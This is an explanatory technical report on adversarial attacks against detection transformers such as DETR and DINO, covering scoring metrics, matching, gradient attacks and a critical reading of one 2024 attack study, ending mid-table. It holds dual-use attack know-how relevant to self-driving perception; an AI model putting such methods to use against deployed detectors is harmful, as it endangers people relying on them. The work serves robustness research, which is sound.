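# Adversarial robustness of object detection transformers

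## How a detection transformer finds objects, and what an attack on it changes

Object detection means finding the objects in an image, naming the class of each ("dog", "bicycle") and drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around it. Mobile robots and self-driving cars depend on it to locate people, vehicles and obstacles. A detection transformer is a neural network that detects objects using a transformer, the architecture also used in large language models. It has a fixed number of output slots and fills each one with a label and a box. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presented the first such network, DETR, and the later models in this report descend from it.

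An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong output. The altered photograph can look the same as the original to a person, but the detector may miss a dog, label it a cat, put its box in the wrong place or report a dog on an empty lawn. A detector's adversarial robustness is the extent to which its detections stay correct under such changes.

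### How detections are scored

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. Evaluators compare each box with the one a human annotator drew, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two squares of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. A box counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with a true object passes some threshold, but a second box on the same object counts as wrong.

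Precision is the share of the returned boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the true objects that the detector found. If a set of images contains eight bicycles and the detector returns ten bicycle boxes, six of them right, its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.75. Accepting boxes of lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted by adding boxes from the most to the least confident.

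Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that area over all classes. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories, the usual score also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted square above would count as correct at four of the ten. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) uses this averaged score to measure attacks, as do most earlier papers. Many papers call the score AP, and some write 42.0 as 0.420. An attack's strength is usually reported as the fall in mAP, which doesn't by itself show whether the detector missed objects or put their boxes in the wrong place.

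### From pixels to a set of boxes

DETR first passes an image through a backbone, an ordinary convolutional network such as ResNet-50, which shrinks it by a factor of 32 in each direction. A photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, 800 pixels high and 1,024 wide, becomes a grid of 800 cells (25 by 32), each described by 2,048 numbers. Another layer reduces these to 256 numbers per cell, and DETR adds a positional encoding, a pattern of numbers that marks the cell's place in the image.

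The 800 vectors then go through the encoder, which relates image regions to one another by self-attention. In each encoder layer, three learned linear transformations turn the vector of every cell $i$ into a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The layer computes how strongly cell $i$ draws on cell $j$, and uses these weights to mix the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d'})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i^\top k_l/\sqrt{d'})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

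Here $d'$ is the length of the vectors. The weights for one cell add up to 1. DETR does this in eight parallel "heads" with separate transformations, in each of six encoder layers. This is dense attention because every cell can draw on every other, and the example image requires 640,000 weights per head and layer. In a test by Carion and colleagues, a version of DETR without encoder layers scored 3.9 points lower overall and 6.0 points lower on large objects. Their attention maps suggest that the network has already separated one object from its neighbours by the last encoder layer.

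The decoder then processes 100 object queries. Each query is a learned vector that is the same for every image and is the starting point for one output slot. In each of the six decoder layers, the queries first exchange information through self-attention and then read from the encoder's output through cross-attention. A query's hidden state is the vector it holds after a decoder layer. After training, the slots specialise in certain areas of the image and box sizes, but not strongly in classes.

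Two output heads turn the hidden state $h_i$ of each query into a detection. In the notation of Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, slightly simplified,

$$\hat p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LL}(h_i)\big), \qquad \hat b_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(h_i)\big).$$

LL is a single linear layer that gives one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. MLP is a small three-layer network with four outputs, and the sigmoid maps each output to a value between 0 and 1. These values are the box's centre (across and down), height and width as fractions of the image's dimensions. In the example photograph, an output of (0.25, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20) is a box centred 256 pixels from the left and 480 from the top, 240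 pixels high and about 205 wide.

When an image contains two objects, 98 of DETR's 100 slots have no object to detect. DETR has an extra label for these, the no-object class, written $\varnothing$. This class shares a softmax with the real classes, so anything that raises its probability lowers theirs. When evaluating on COCO, Carion and colleagues give each slot whose most likely label is "no object" its second most likely label, with that label's confidence, because this raises the score by about 2 points. A slot that an attack has pushed into the no-object class can therefore remain among the scored detections, but with low confidence.

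The number of slots also limits DETR to 100 boxes per image, including any for false objects that an attack creates. When its designers filled an image with 100 copies of one object, DETR found only about 30 of them.

### Matching and the training loss

To train DETR, one has to compare its 100 predictions with the true objects, and nothing in the architecture fixes which slot should report which object. DETR settles this anew for every image by bipartite matching, the one-to-one pairing of queries with true objects that has the lowest total cost. Pad the list of true objects with $\varnothing$ until it has $N = 100$ entries, and let $\sigma$ be a way of assigning the predictions to them. The matching is

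$$\hat\sigma = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal L_{\text{match}}\big(y_i, \hat y_{\sigma(i)}\big),$$

where the cost of pairing a true object of class $c_i$ and box $b_i$ with a prediction is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{match}} = -\hat p_{\sigma(i)}(c_i) + \mathcal L_{\text{box}}\big(b_i, \hat b_{\sigma(i)}\big).$$

A prediction matches the bicycle well if it gives "bicycle" a high probability and its box lies close to the true one. Every prediction gets the same score when paired with $\varnothing$, so only the pairings with real objects affect which overall pairing is best. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly.

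The box term combines two measures of error:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{box}}(b, \hat b) = 2\,G(b, \hat b) + 5\sum_{k=1}^{4}\lvert b_k - \hat b_k\rvert ,$$

where $b$ is the true box and $\hat b$ the predicted one. The second part adds up the differences between the four coordinates. On its own it would punish a large box more than a small one for the same relative error, and the first part, the generalised IoU loss $G$, corrects for that. It equals 1 minus the IoU, plus a penalty for the empty space in the smallest box that encloses both. Of the two, the overlap measure carries most of the weight: training without it cost DETR 4.8 points, and training without the coordinate differences cost 0.7.

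With the pairing in hand, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{train}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_i \;+ \sum_{i\,:\,c_i \neq \varnothing} B_i .$$

$P_i$ is the probability that the query paired with entry $i$ assigns to the correct label $c_i$, and $B_i$ is that pair's box loss. The second sum skips the empty slots because they have no true box. COCO images contain about seven objects on average, so most slots are empty. Carion and colleagues divide the logarithmic term for empty slots by 10 to keep these slots from dominating the loss.

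During training, DETR applies this loss after each decoder layer. The same two heads compute a full set of labels and boxes from each layer's output, and each set adds its own loss, called an intermediate or auxiliary loss. Each layer's output also gets its own matching, so one query may have the dog as its target in layer 2 and nothing in layer 3 (*Understanding differences in applying DETR to natural and medical images*, 2024). After training, DETR uses only the last layer's output. Each layer refines the predictions of the one before, and AP rises by 8.2 points between the first and the last. An attacker can also target the earlier layers, as one of the attacks in the next section does.

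### A pairing that shifts under attack

An attack keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the image's pixels, often to raise the same loss that training lowers by adjusting the parameters. That loss depends on how predictions are paired with labeled objects, and the pairing depends on the predictions, which the attack is changing.

A small example shows what follows. Suppose that three queries are near the dog and the bicycle, with these matching costs:

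| Query | Cost for the dog | Cost for the bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The best pairing assigns the dog to query A and the bicycle to query B, for a total of 0.7. This leaves query C without an object, so its target is $\varnothing$. The second-best pairing assigns the bicycle to C instead of B, for a total of 0.8.

Now suppose an attack makes B's bicycle prediction slightly worse, raising its matching cost from 0.5 to 0.7. The old pairing then has a total cost of 0.9, while the runner-up's total is still 0.8. If the attacker recomputes the matching at this point, C is matched to the bicycle and B's target becomes "no object" ($\varnothing$). The attack had been raising the loss by lowering B's probability for "bicycle", but now it has to lower B's probability for $\varnothing$ instead. Since the probabilities add up to 1, some of what $\varnothing$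 loses may go back to "bicycle", which would undo some of the attack's earlier damage. The attack also makes C's bicycle prediction worse, and once C's cost for the bicycle rises above 0.7 as well, the pairing flips back and the attack's objective changes again.

Keeping the original pairing fixed only partly solves the problem, because the attack then doesn't target query C. C was nearly as good a candidate for the bicycle as B, so it could still detect the bicycle after B fails. To hide the bicycle, the attack has to target every query that might detect it.

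This instability also occurs during training, and in *DN-DETR*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attribute part of DETR's slow training to it. A small change in the costs can rearrange the matching, so a query's target object can change from one pass over the data to the next. The paper's measure of instability is the number of queries in each image whose match has changed since the previous pass. In the example above the count is 2, since B lost the bicycle and C gained it. The COCO validation images have 7.36 objects each on average, so the average count could be at most twice that, or 14.72. However, the paper's evidence comes from networks still in training, where the problem was worst in the early stages, whereas an attacker normally faces a finished model.

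*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of how to remove hidden triggers from detectors, provides more direct evidence. Its method includes a search for adversarial images, which worked poorly on DINO, a later detection transformer, when it used the model's own matching. The paper explains that, as in the example, the matched set shifts between steps as the search changes a prediction's class. Ignoring the class and treating every prediction whose IoU with the targeted object exceeds 0.5 as a match gave clearly better results against both kinds of backdoor tested. In the dog-and-bicycle case, this rule would probably match both B and C. It should help less when the attack also moves the boxes, because then the overlaps shift too.

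Other detectors have a milder form of the problem. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) reports that as the pixels change, a detector may predict a different box around the same object at each step. The paper's attack picks its targets once, on the clean image, and then matches the current boxes to them by similarity.

### What convolutional detectors have that DETR lacks

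Most earlier detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, SSD and the YOLO family, are convolutional networks that start from a large set of candidate boxes. Some first propose regions that seem to contain an object. Others begin with anchors, a dense grid of preset boxes, and predict how far each should move. Many also compute an objectness score, which estimates whether a location contains any object. Because dozens of candidates can cover the same object, the detector then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the most confident box, deletes those that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the rest.

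Attackers have targeted each of these parts. They have suppressed region proposals, disturbed anchors and lowered objectness scores. *Daedalus* (2019) attacks the clean-up step, NMS. It shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap enough for NMS to delete them, so the detector outputs many redundant boxes. The attack also worked from printed posters.

DETR has no region proposals, anchors, dense objectness map or NMS. Self-attention between its queries in the decoder suppresses duplicates instead. Carion and colleagues checked this by adding NMS after each decoder layer. It improved the output of the first layer, where the queries have not yet exchanged information and several may predict the same object, but slightly harmed the output of the last layers, where it deleted correct boxes. According to Jayasundara and colleagues, attacks designed around the components DETR lacks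 are much less effective on detection transformers.

That argument concerns particular attacks and is not evidence of general robustness. DETR still computes class probabilities and box coordinates from pixels in differentiable steps, so an attacker can compute gradients through them. Each slot's no-object probability also serves much of the purpose of an objectness score in other detectors, and is just as open to manipulation.

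### Deformable DETR and DINO

The original DETR was slow to train and weak on small objects. After 500 passes over the training data, it matched an improved Faster R-CNN at 42.0 AP on COCO, but it scored lower on small objects (20.5 against 26.6) and higher on large ones (61.1 against 53.4). Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, attribute both weaknesses to dense attention. At the start of training, each cell spreads its attention almost evenly over the whole image, and the model takes a long time to learn to concentrate it. The encoder's computation also grows with the square of the number of cells, which rules out the fine grids that small objects need.

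Their replacement is deformable attention, in which each query reads only a few sampled locations. "Query" here means whatever is doing the reading: an image cell in the encoder, an object query in the decoder. It has a reference point $p_q$ in the image, and from its vector a linear layer predicts $K$ offsets $\Delta p_{qk}$ together with $K$ weights $A_{qk}$ that add up to 1. For a single head, and without the learned projections, the output is

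$$\mathrm{DeformAttn}(q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{qk}\; x\big(p_q + \Delta p_{qk}\big),$$

where $x(\cdot)$ is the image feature at that location, interpolated if the location falls between cells. The standard model reads four points per head on each of four grids of different fineness. That makes 16 locations per head, where dense attention on the example photograph weighs all 800. The encoder's cost now grows in proportion to the number of cells, and Zhu and colleagues reached 43.8 AP, and 26.4 on small objects, in 50 passes instead of 500. They also raised the number of object queries from 100 to 300.

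Dense attention computes its weights by comparing pairs of cells, so changing one cell can alter the output for all the others. In deformable attention, a changed cell directly affects only the queries that sample it, but the model predicts the sampling locations, so an attack can try to move them.

DINO (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which builds on these ideas, is the other model that recurs in the attack literature. It keeps deformable attention and treats each query as a box, with a position and a size, that every decoder layer refines. With a large backbone and extra training data, it reached 63.3 AP on COCO's test set, a record in 2022. During training, DINO receives extra queries made by adding random noise to true boxes. If the noise is small, the model has to recover the true box, and if it is larger, the correct answer is "no object". This makes the matching more stable and discourages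 duplicates. The noise is added only to the decoder's input boxes, never to the image, so it does not train the model against altered images.

DINO is a partial exception to the claim that detection transformers have nothing like a region proposal. DETR's queries start out the same for every image, whereas DINO picks the highest-scoring locations in the encoder's output and uses them as starting boxes. This idea comes from a variant of Deformable DETR, whose paper calls the boxes region proposals. An attack that lowers the scores of the right locations could therefore do harm before the decoder begins.

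### What the attacker may change and know

Two restrictions on how an attacker may change the image are common. In a bounded perturbation, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than a set budget $\epsilon$. The condition is $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. A typical budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255 on which digital images store colour. A value of 120 can then end up anywhere from 112 to 128, which people rarely notice. With an adversarial patch, the attacker may set the pixels of a small region freely but must leave the rest of the image unchanged. People can see a patch, but an attacker can print one and place it in a real scene.

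In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) use three measures of the change to an image: the number of altered pixels ($L_0$), the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images ($L_2$), and the largest single change ($L_\infty$). They do not claim that any of these captures human perception exactly.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model, including its architecture and all its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the altered image on a different model, called a surrogate, and hopes that it also fools the victim. White-box results show how badly a detector can fail when the attacker has full access, while transfer results are closer to what someone could achieve against a commercial system without seeing its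 internals.

Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack is designed to produce a particular wrong answer, such as "cat" for the dog, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any error.

### Three gradient attacks

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect that small changes, such as 8 steps in 255, can have to the large number of pixels in an image. If each of the $n$ input values to a linear score $w^\top x$ moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have an average size of $m$, the score grows by $\epsilon m n$. The example photograph has about 2.46 million colour values, so with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $m = 0.0001$ the score rises by 7.7. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but the argument holds well enough over short distances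 to suggest an attack.

That attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and takes one step of the full permitted size:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y$ for the correct answer. In a targeted attack, $y$ is instead the wrong answer the attacker wants, and the plus sign becomes a minus. In DETR, the gradient runs from the output heads back through the decoder, encoder and backbone to the image. $J$ can be the whole training loss or any part of it.

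A single large step assumes that the gradient stays roughly the same all the way, and in a deep network it does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

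$\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel outside the budget to its edge. Jayasundara and colleagues, for example, use $\epsilon = 8/255$, $\alpha = 2/255$ and ten steps from a random starting point within the budget. Four steps in one direction can move a pixel from its original value to the limit, and the remaining steps let it reverse direction if the gradient changes.

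Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images, the final loss hardly varied. Those experiments used image classifiers, where each image has one fixed correct label. The argument may not hold for a detector if the attacker recomputes the matching during the attack, because the loss can jump whenever the matching changes.

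The attack of Carlini and Wagner turns the problem around. FGSM and PGD fix a budget and do as much damage as they can within it; this one fixes the wrong answer and searches for the smallest change that produces it. In its $L_2$ form it minimises

$$\lVert x_{\text{adv}} - x\rVert_2^2 + c\, f(x_{\text{adv}}), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z$ are the logits and $t$ is the target class. The function $f$ measures by how much the strongest other class still leads the target. The attack tries different values of the constant $c$ and keeps the smallest that works, because a large one makes the search rush to the wrong label and forget about keeping the change small. To stay within valid pixel values it sets $x_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$ and optimises $w$, which can take any value while the result always lies between 0 and 1.

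The choice of $f$ came out of a comparison of seven candidates, in which the best needed about a third of the distortion of the worst. Cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work had mostly recommended, was the worst performer. The trouble lies in the softmax. Around a confidently classified image the probabilities barely respond to the pixels, and the gradient is many thousands of times smaller than it is near the decision boundary. Logits respond much more evenly. (Attacks on attention run into a similar difficulty, since attention weights also come out of a softmax.)

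In DETR, the same function applies to each query separately, and the no-object class $\varnothing$ can serve as the target. If the query on the bicycle has a logit of 4.0 for "bicycle", 1.5 for $\varnothing$ and lower logits for all other classes, then $f$ starts at 2.5 and reaches 0 when the "bicycle" and $\varnothing$ logits are equal. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops there, and a larger $\kappa$ makes it continue until the $\varnothing$ logit is higher by $\kappa$.

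## Attacking DETR through its class probabilities, boxes and intermediate decoder layers

Nazeri and colleagues at Clemson University ran all three of these gradient attacks on DETR, then built a new attack that also targets the boxes and the earlier decoder layers. The figures below come from their December 2024 preprint. The journal *Applied Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

### Attacks on the labels alone

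Nazeri and colleagues adapt FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack from image classification to DETR by leaving the boxes out of the loss and attacking only the labels.

In FGSM and PGD, the loss $J$ is the cross-entropy between DETR's class probabilities and the true classes. It is the first sum of the training loss, $-\sum_i \log P_i$, without the box terms $B_i$. Raising it lowers the probability of "bicycle" in the slot that detected the bicycle. In a slot that detected nothing, the correct label is $\varnothing$, so raising the loss lowers the probability of $\varnothing$ and tends to add a nonexistent object. Nazeri and colleagues count both relabelled and nonexistent objects as successes. They do not report how they weight the empty slots, although about 93 of the 100 slots are empty on an average COCO image. Unless the attack scales down those slots' part of the loss, as DETR's training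 does, it could raise $J$ largely by adding nonexistent objects.

In the Carlini-Wagner version, Nazeri and colleagues fix the constant $c$ at 1, 3 or 5 instead of searching for the smallest value that works. Their formula covers one set of logits. They do not explain how they combine the 100 sets that DETR produces, or how they pair queries with true objects during an attack. If they recompute the matching at every step, the objective can jump, as in the dog-and-bicycle example.

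An attack can move the boxes even when its loss leaves them out, because DETR predicts a slot's label and box from the same hidden state $h_i$. To make "bicycle" less likely, the attack has to change $h_i$, and the box head then computes its coordinates from the changed vector. The loss does not control where the box moves, if it moves at all.

### Four models and two sets of photographs

The study covers four versions of DETR, which use either a ResNet-50 or a deeper ResNet-101 backbone, each in a plain and a dilated form. In the dilated form, called DC5, the last stage of the backbone skips one reduction in resolution. The photograph of the dog and the bicycle then becomes a grid of 50 by 64 cells instead of 25 by 32, and each encoder layer computes 16 times as many attention weights.

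Nazeri and colleagues attacked these models on the 5,000 validation images of COCO and on 1,871 images from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes with nine classes. KITTI's test images have no public annotations, so they divided its training images three to one, retrained the models for 25 passes, and took their validation images from the training set too. The retrained DETRs were fairly weak detectors, scoring between 0.352 and 0.383 AP on clean images, while Faster R-CNN reached 0.553 after the same number of passes. DETR matches an improved Faster R-CNN on COCO, so the gap on KITTI probably means that 25 passes were too few for a model that learns slowly. The KITTI results are therefore a less certain guide to how a well-trained driving system would respond to these attacks.

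On COCO, DETR-R50 scores 0.420 on clean images. One FGSM step of 0.03, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, lowers the score to 0.327, a step of 0.05 to 0.293 and a step of 0.1 to 0.188. Ten steps of PGD do far more damage, lowering it to 0.095 or 0.070, depending on the setting. The 200-step Carlini-Wagner attack lowers it to 0.135, 0.105 and 0.087 as $c$ rises from 1 to 5. Jayasundara and colleagues found that random noise of up to 8/255 lowered the same model's mAP only from 42.1 to 39.9. The deeper backbone gives little protection, since the stronger PGD setting leaves all four models between 0.060 and 0.073 on COCO and between 0.023 and 0.034 on KITTI.

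Average recall, the share of true objects found with up to 100 boxes per image, also falls, from 0.574 to 0.209 for DETR-R50 on COCO under the weaker PGD setting. Extra false boxes lower precision, but they lower recall only if they take up slots that real objects need. The drop therefore shows that DETR lost objects it had previously found, by mislabeling them or placing their boxes badly, though average precision and recall cannot distinguish between these failures.

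A few of the results look odd. For the dilated ResNet-101 model under the Carlini-Wagner attack, recall on COCO rises from 0.172 at $c=1$ to 0.246 at $c=3$, while AP falls as expected. Recall falls steadily in the other three models, so 0.172 is probably a misprint. On KITTI, the smallest FGSM step lowers DETR-R50's score only from 0.378 to 0.324, but takes the other three models down to between 0.209 and 0.233. The study reports no repeated runs, so it doesn't show how much these figures vary by chance.

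### The PGD step size and its limit

Nazeri and colleagues list two PGD settings, $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and a limit of 10/255 (about 0.039) on the change. In their PGD formula, however, $\epsilon$ is the size of each step rather than the total budget, so a single step at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is about two and a half times the limit.

On the most natural reading, the limit applies to the total change from the original image. With steps of 0.1, the first step then moves nearly every colour value to the edge of its allowed range, 10 up or 10 down, and each later step either leaves it there or moves it to the opposite edge. Ten steps therefore test at most ten such patterns, with no values in between. With steps of 0.03, or 7.65/255, a value needs two steps to reach the edge and three to cross to the other side. The two settings would then have the same budget, and the difference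 between 0.095 and 0.070 would come from the search, not from a larger change to the image. For FGSM, $\epsilon$ is both the step and the budget, so PGD at 0.1 and FGSM at 0.1 would be attacks of very different size.

Nazeri and colleagues describe the projection as limiting the perturbation "at each step", which could also mean that their code limits each step separately. Ten steps could then add up to 100/255, which anyone would notice, and they do remark that PGD's changes are relatively large. The mismatch could instead come from units. DETR's standard preprocessing rescales the colours so that one unit is roughly 57 levels on the 255 scale. Steps of 0.03 and 0.1 in those units would be about 1.7/255 and 5.7/255, both within the limit.

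How these numbers compare with other work depends on which reading is correct. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called AFOG, which reduces DETR-R50 to 4.1 mAP (0.041) with ten steps and a budget of 8/255, according to the comparison by Jayasundara and colleagues. If Nazeri and colleagues stayed within 10/255, their PGD attack did less damage with a slightly larger budget, which would suggest that attacking the labels alone misses some of the model's weaknesses. If they went far beyond 10/255, the gap between the two attacks is even wider. Either way, ten gradient steps against the labels reduced DETR-R50's score by more than three quarters.

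### Why an attacker might add the boxes

A detection counts as wrong if either its label or its box is wrong, so moving the box helps an attack only where the label is still correct. If the attack has already changed a bicycle's label to "cat", moving the box as well gains nothing for that prediction.

The no-object class makes this more common than one might expect. Suppose a Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ lowers the bicycle's logit and stops once it equals the logit of $\varnothing$. If the other logits are low, both labels have a probability near 0.5. Under the rule that Carion and colleagues use on COCO, where the runner-up label replaces a winning $\varnothing$, the detector would still output a well-placed box labelled "bicycle" with a confidence near 0.5, and the evaluation would often count it as correct. If the attack also shifted the box, the detection would count as a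 failure. The rule helps the detector less when the attack pushes the bicycle's logit well below that of $\varnothing$, because the confidence of "bicycle" then falls and the box ranks below many others.

Nazeri and colleagues mainly aim to make the detector mislabel objects. They also target the boxes, because they expect misplaced boxes to degrade the detector further, and the decoder's earlier layers, because these are specific to DETR's design.

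### The opening step

Their attack has two stages. It begins with a single step along the gradient of the class loss, summed over the whole decoder:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\nabla_x J_{\text{cls}}, \qquad J_{\text{cls}} = J^{\,o}_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{k} J^{\,k}_{\text{cls}} .$$

$J^{\,o}_{\text{cls}}$ is the cross-entropy of the final output, and $J^{\,k}_{\text{cls}}$ is the cross-entropy of the labels computed from the hidden states after decoder layer $k$. An attacker who has the trained model can still compute these losses by passing the hidden states through the output heads. Nazeri and colleagues let $k$ run up to the total number of decoder layers, which would count the last layer twice, so they probably mean the five layers before it. They set $\alpha$ to 0.3.

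Unlike FGSM, this step uses the gradient itself and not just its signs, so the perturbation shrinks with the gradient. For cross-entropy, the gradient is smallest where DETR is most confident. If a slot gives "dog" a probability of 0.99, the loss changes by only about 0.01 for each unit of change in the dog logit, compared with 0.4 at a probability of 0.6. The first step therefore acts mainly on detections DETR is unsure of. Nazeri and colleagues intend it to leave some adversarial effect if the second stage fails. Whether it does depends on the size of the gradients, which they do not report.

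Combining the layers' losses can also produce conflicting gradients if the attack matches each layer separately, as DETR's training does. If a query's target is the dog in layer 2 but $\varnothing$ (no object) in layer 3, raising the layer 2 loss makes "dog" less likely in that layer. Raising the layer 3 loss makes $\varnothing$ less likely and may well make "dog" more likely, and in that case the two gradients partly cancel out.

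### The second stage

The slightly altered image $x'$ now takes the place of the original. For up to 200 steps, the attack adjusts the free variable $w$ of the Carlini-Wagner method to lower a total of four terms:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}} = \omega_1\lVert x_{\text{adv}} - x'\rVert_2^2 + \omega_2\, c\, f(x_{\text{adv}}) - \omega_3 \Big(J^{\,o}_{\text{bb}} + \sum_k J^{\,k}_{\text{bb}}\Big) - \omega_4 \Big(J^{\,o}_{\text{iou}} + \sum_k J^{\,k}_{\text{iou}}\Big).$$

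$J_{\text{bb}}$ is the $L_1$ loss, the summed absolute differences between the true and predicted box coordinates, and $J_{\text{iou}}$ is the generalised IoU loss. The constant $c$ is 0.8. Nazeri and colleagues chose the weights $\omega_1$ to $\omega_4$ by grid search, but report neither the values nor the images used for the search.

The earlier decoder layers contribute only class losses in the first stage. In the second stage they contribute only box losses, because $f$ compares only the logits of the final output. The second stage, which does most of the optimisation, therefore never directly attacks the labels that the earlier layers would predict.

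The distance term measures the change from $x'$ rather than from the original photograph, so it leaves out the attack's first step and can be small even when the total change is not. Nazeri and colleagues chose this deliberately, to keep the result close to an image that is already slightly adversarial.

### Generalised IoU

The attack takes over both parts of DETR's box loss, the weighted sum that the survey *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) writes out, and gives each a weight of its own. The overlap part rests on generalised IoU, which extends ordinary IoU to boxes that do not touch. Let $A$ be the true box, $B$ the predicted one and $C$ the smallest rectangle that contains both. With $\lvert\cdot\rvert$ for area,

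$$\mathrm{GIoU} = \frac{\lvert A\cap B\rvert}{\lvert A\cup B\rvert} - \frac{\lvert C\rvert - \lvert A\cup B\rvert}{\lvert C\rvert}, \qquad J_{\text{iou}} = 1 - \mathrm{GIoU}.$$

The first fraction is the IoU, and the second is the share of $C$ that neither box covers. GIoU is 1 for identical boxes and approaches $-1$ for small boxes far apart, so the loss ranges from 0 to 2.

The next table shows the effect of moving a 100 by 100 pixel box away from the true one in the 1,024 by 800 photograph. The last column is the number of COCO's ten IoU thresholds the box still passes.

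| Displacement | IoU | Uncovered share of $C$ | GIoU loss | $L_1$ loss | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels right | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 20 right and 20 down | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100 pixels right | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 300 pixels right | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.29 | 0 |

Ordinary IoU is 0 in both of the last two rows, so it gives no gradient once the boxes have separated. Training needs generalised IoU because a predicted box far from its object must still receive a gradient that moves it closer. An attacker starts with a box that overlaps its object well, so ordinary IoU would give a useful gradient from the start. A diagonal shift of 20 pixels along each axis is enough to fail every threshold. Beyond that point, the two box losses keep increasing as the box moves further away, although the score can no longer fall. The attack may therefore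 use some of the permitted change to the image to move boxes that are already wrong, instead of attacking other objects.

### What each sign does

The attack lowers the total loss, so a term with a plus sign shrinks and a term with a minus sign grows in size.

| Term | Sign | Effect of lowering the total | Where the pressure ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from $x'$ | plus | Keeps the image close to $x'$ | When the two images are identical |
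| Class margin $c f$ | plus | Reduces the true label's lead over the strongest other label | When the lead is gone |
| $L_1$ box loss | minus | Increases the error in the coordinates | At the limits of the image |
| Generalised IoU loss | minus | Reduces the overlap, then separates the boxes | As the loss approaches 2 |

For this to work, $f$ has to be the true label's lead, $\max(Z_t - \max_{j\neq t} Z_j,\, -\kappa)$, where $t$ is the true class. The preprint reverses the subtraction, as Carlini and Wagner did for attacks in which $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants. In the earlier example of the bicycle's slot, with logits of 4.0 and 1.5 and $\kappa = 0$, the preprint's version gives $\max(1.5 - 4.0,\, 0) = 0$ when $t$ is the true class. This has no gradient, so the class term would do nothing to any object that DETR labels correctly. The formula above gives 2.5, a lead that the attack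 can reduce.

The gradient steps have a similar problem. The preprint's FGSM formula and its opening step both add the gradient of $-J$, which would lower the cross-entropy and make the correct labels more likely. Its PGD formula adds the gradient of $J$. The code must have had the right signs, since all the attacks reduced AP sharply, but anyone reproducing the attack from the published equations would have to correct them. The formulas above follow the stated aims. The algorithm listing also sets $w$ to zero at the start, which makes the first candidate a uniform grey image with every colour value at 0.5. Presumably the code adds $w$ to a transformed copy of the photograph instead.

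### How the attack compares

The following AP scores are from Nazeri and colleagues. Lower scores mean a stronger attack. "C&W" is the Carlini-Wagner attack on the labels alone.

| Images and model | Clean | PGD, step 0.03 | PGD, step 0.1 | C&W, $c=1$ | C&W, $c=5$ | Their own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, R50 | 0.420 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.135 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| COCO, R50-DC5 | 0.433 | 0.094 | 0.073 | 0.111 | 0.081 | 0.047 |
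| COCO, R101 | 0.435 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.063 |
| COCO, R101-DC5 | 0.449 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.130 | 0.087 | 0.034 |
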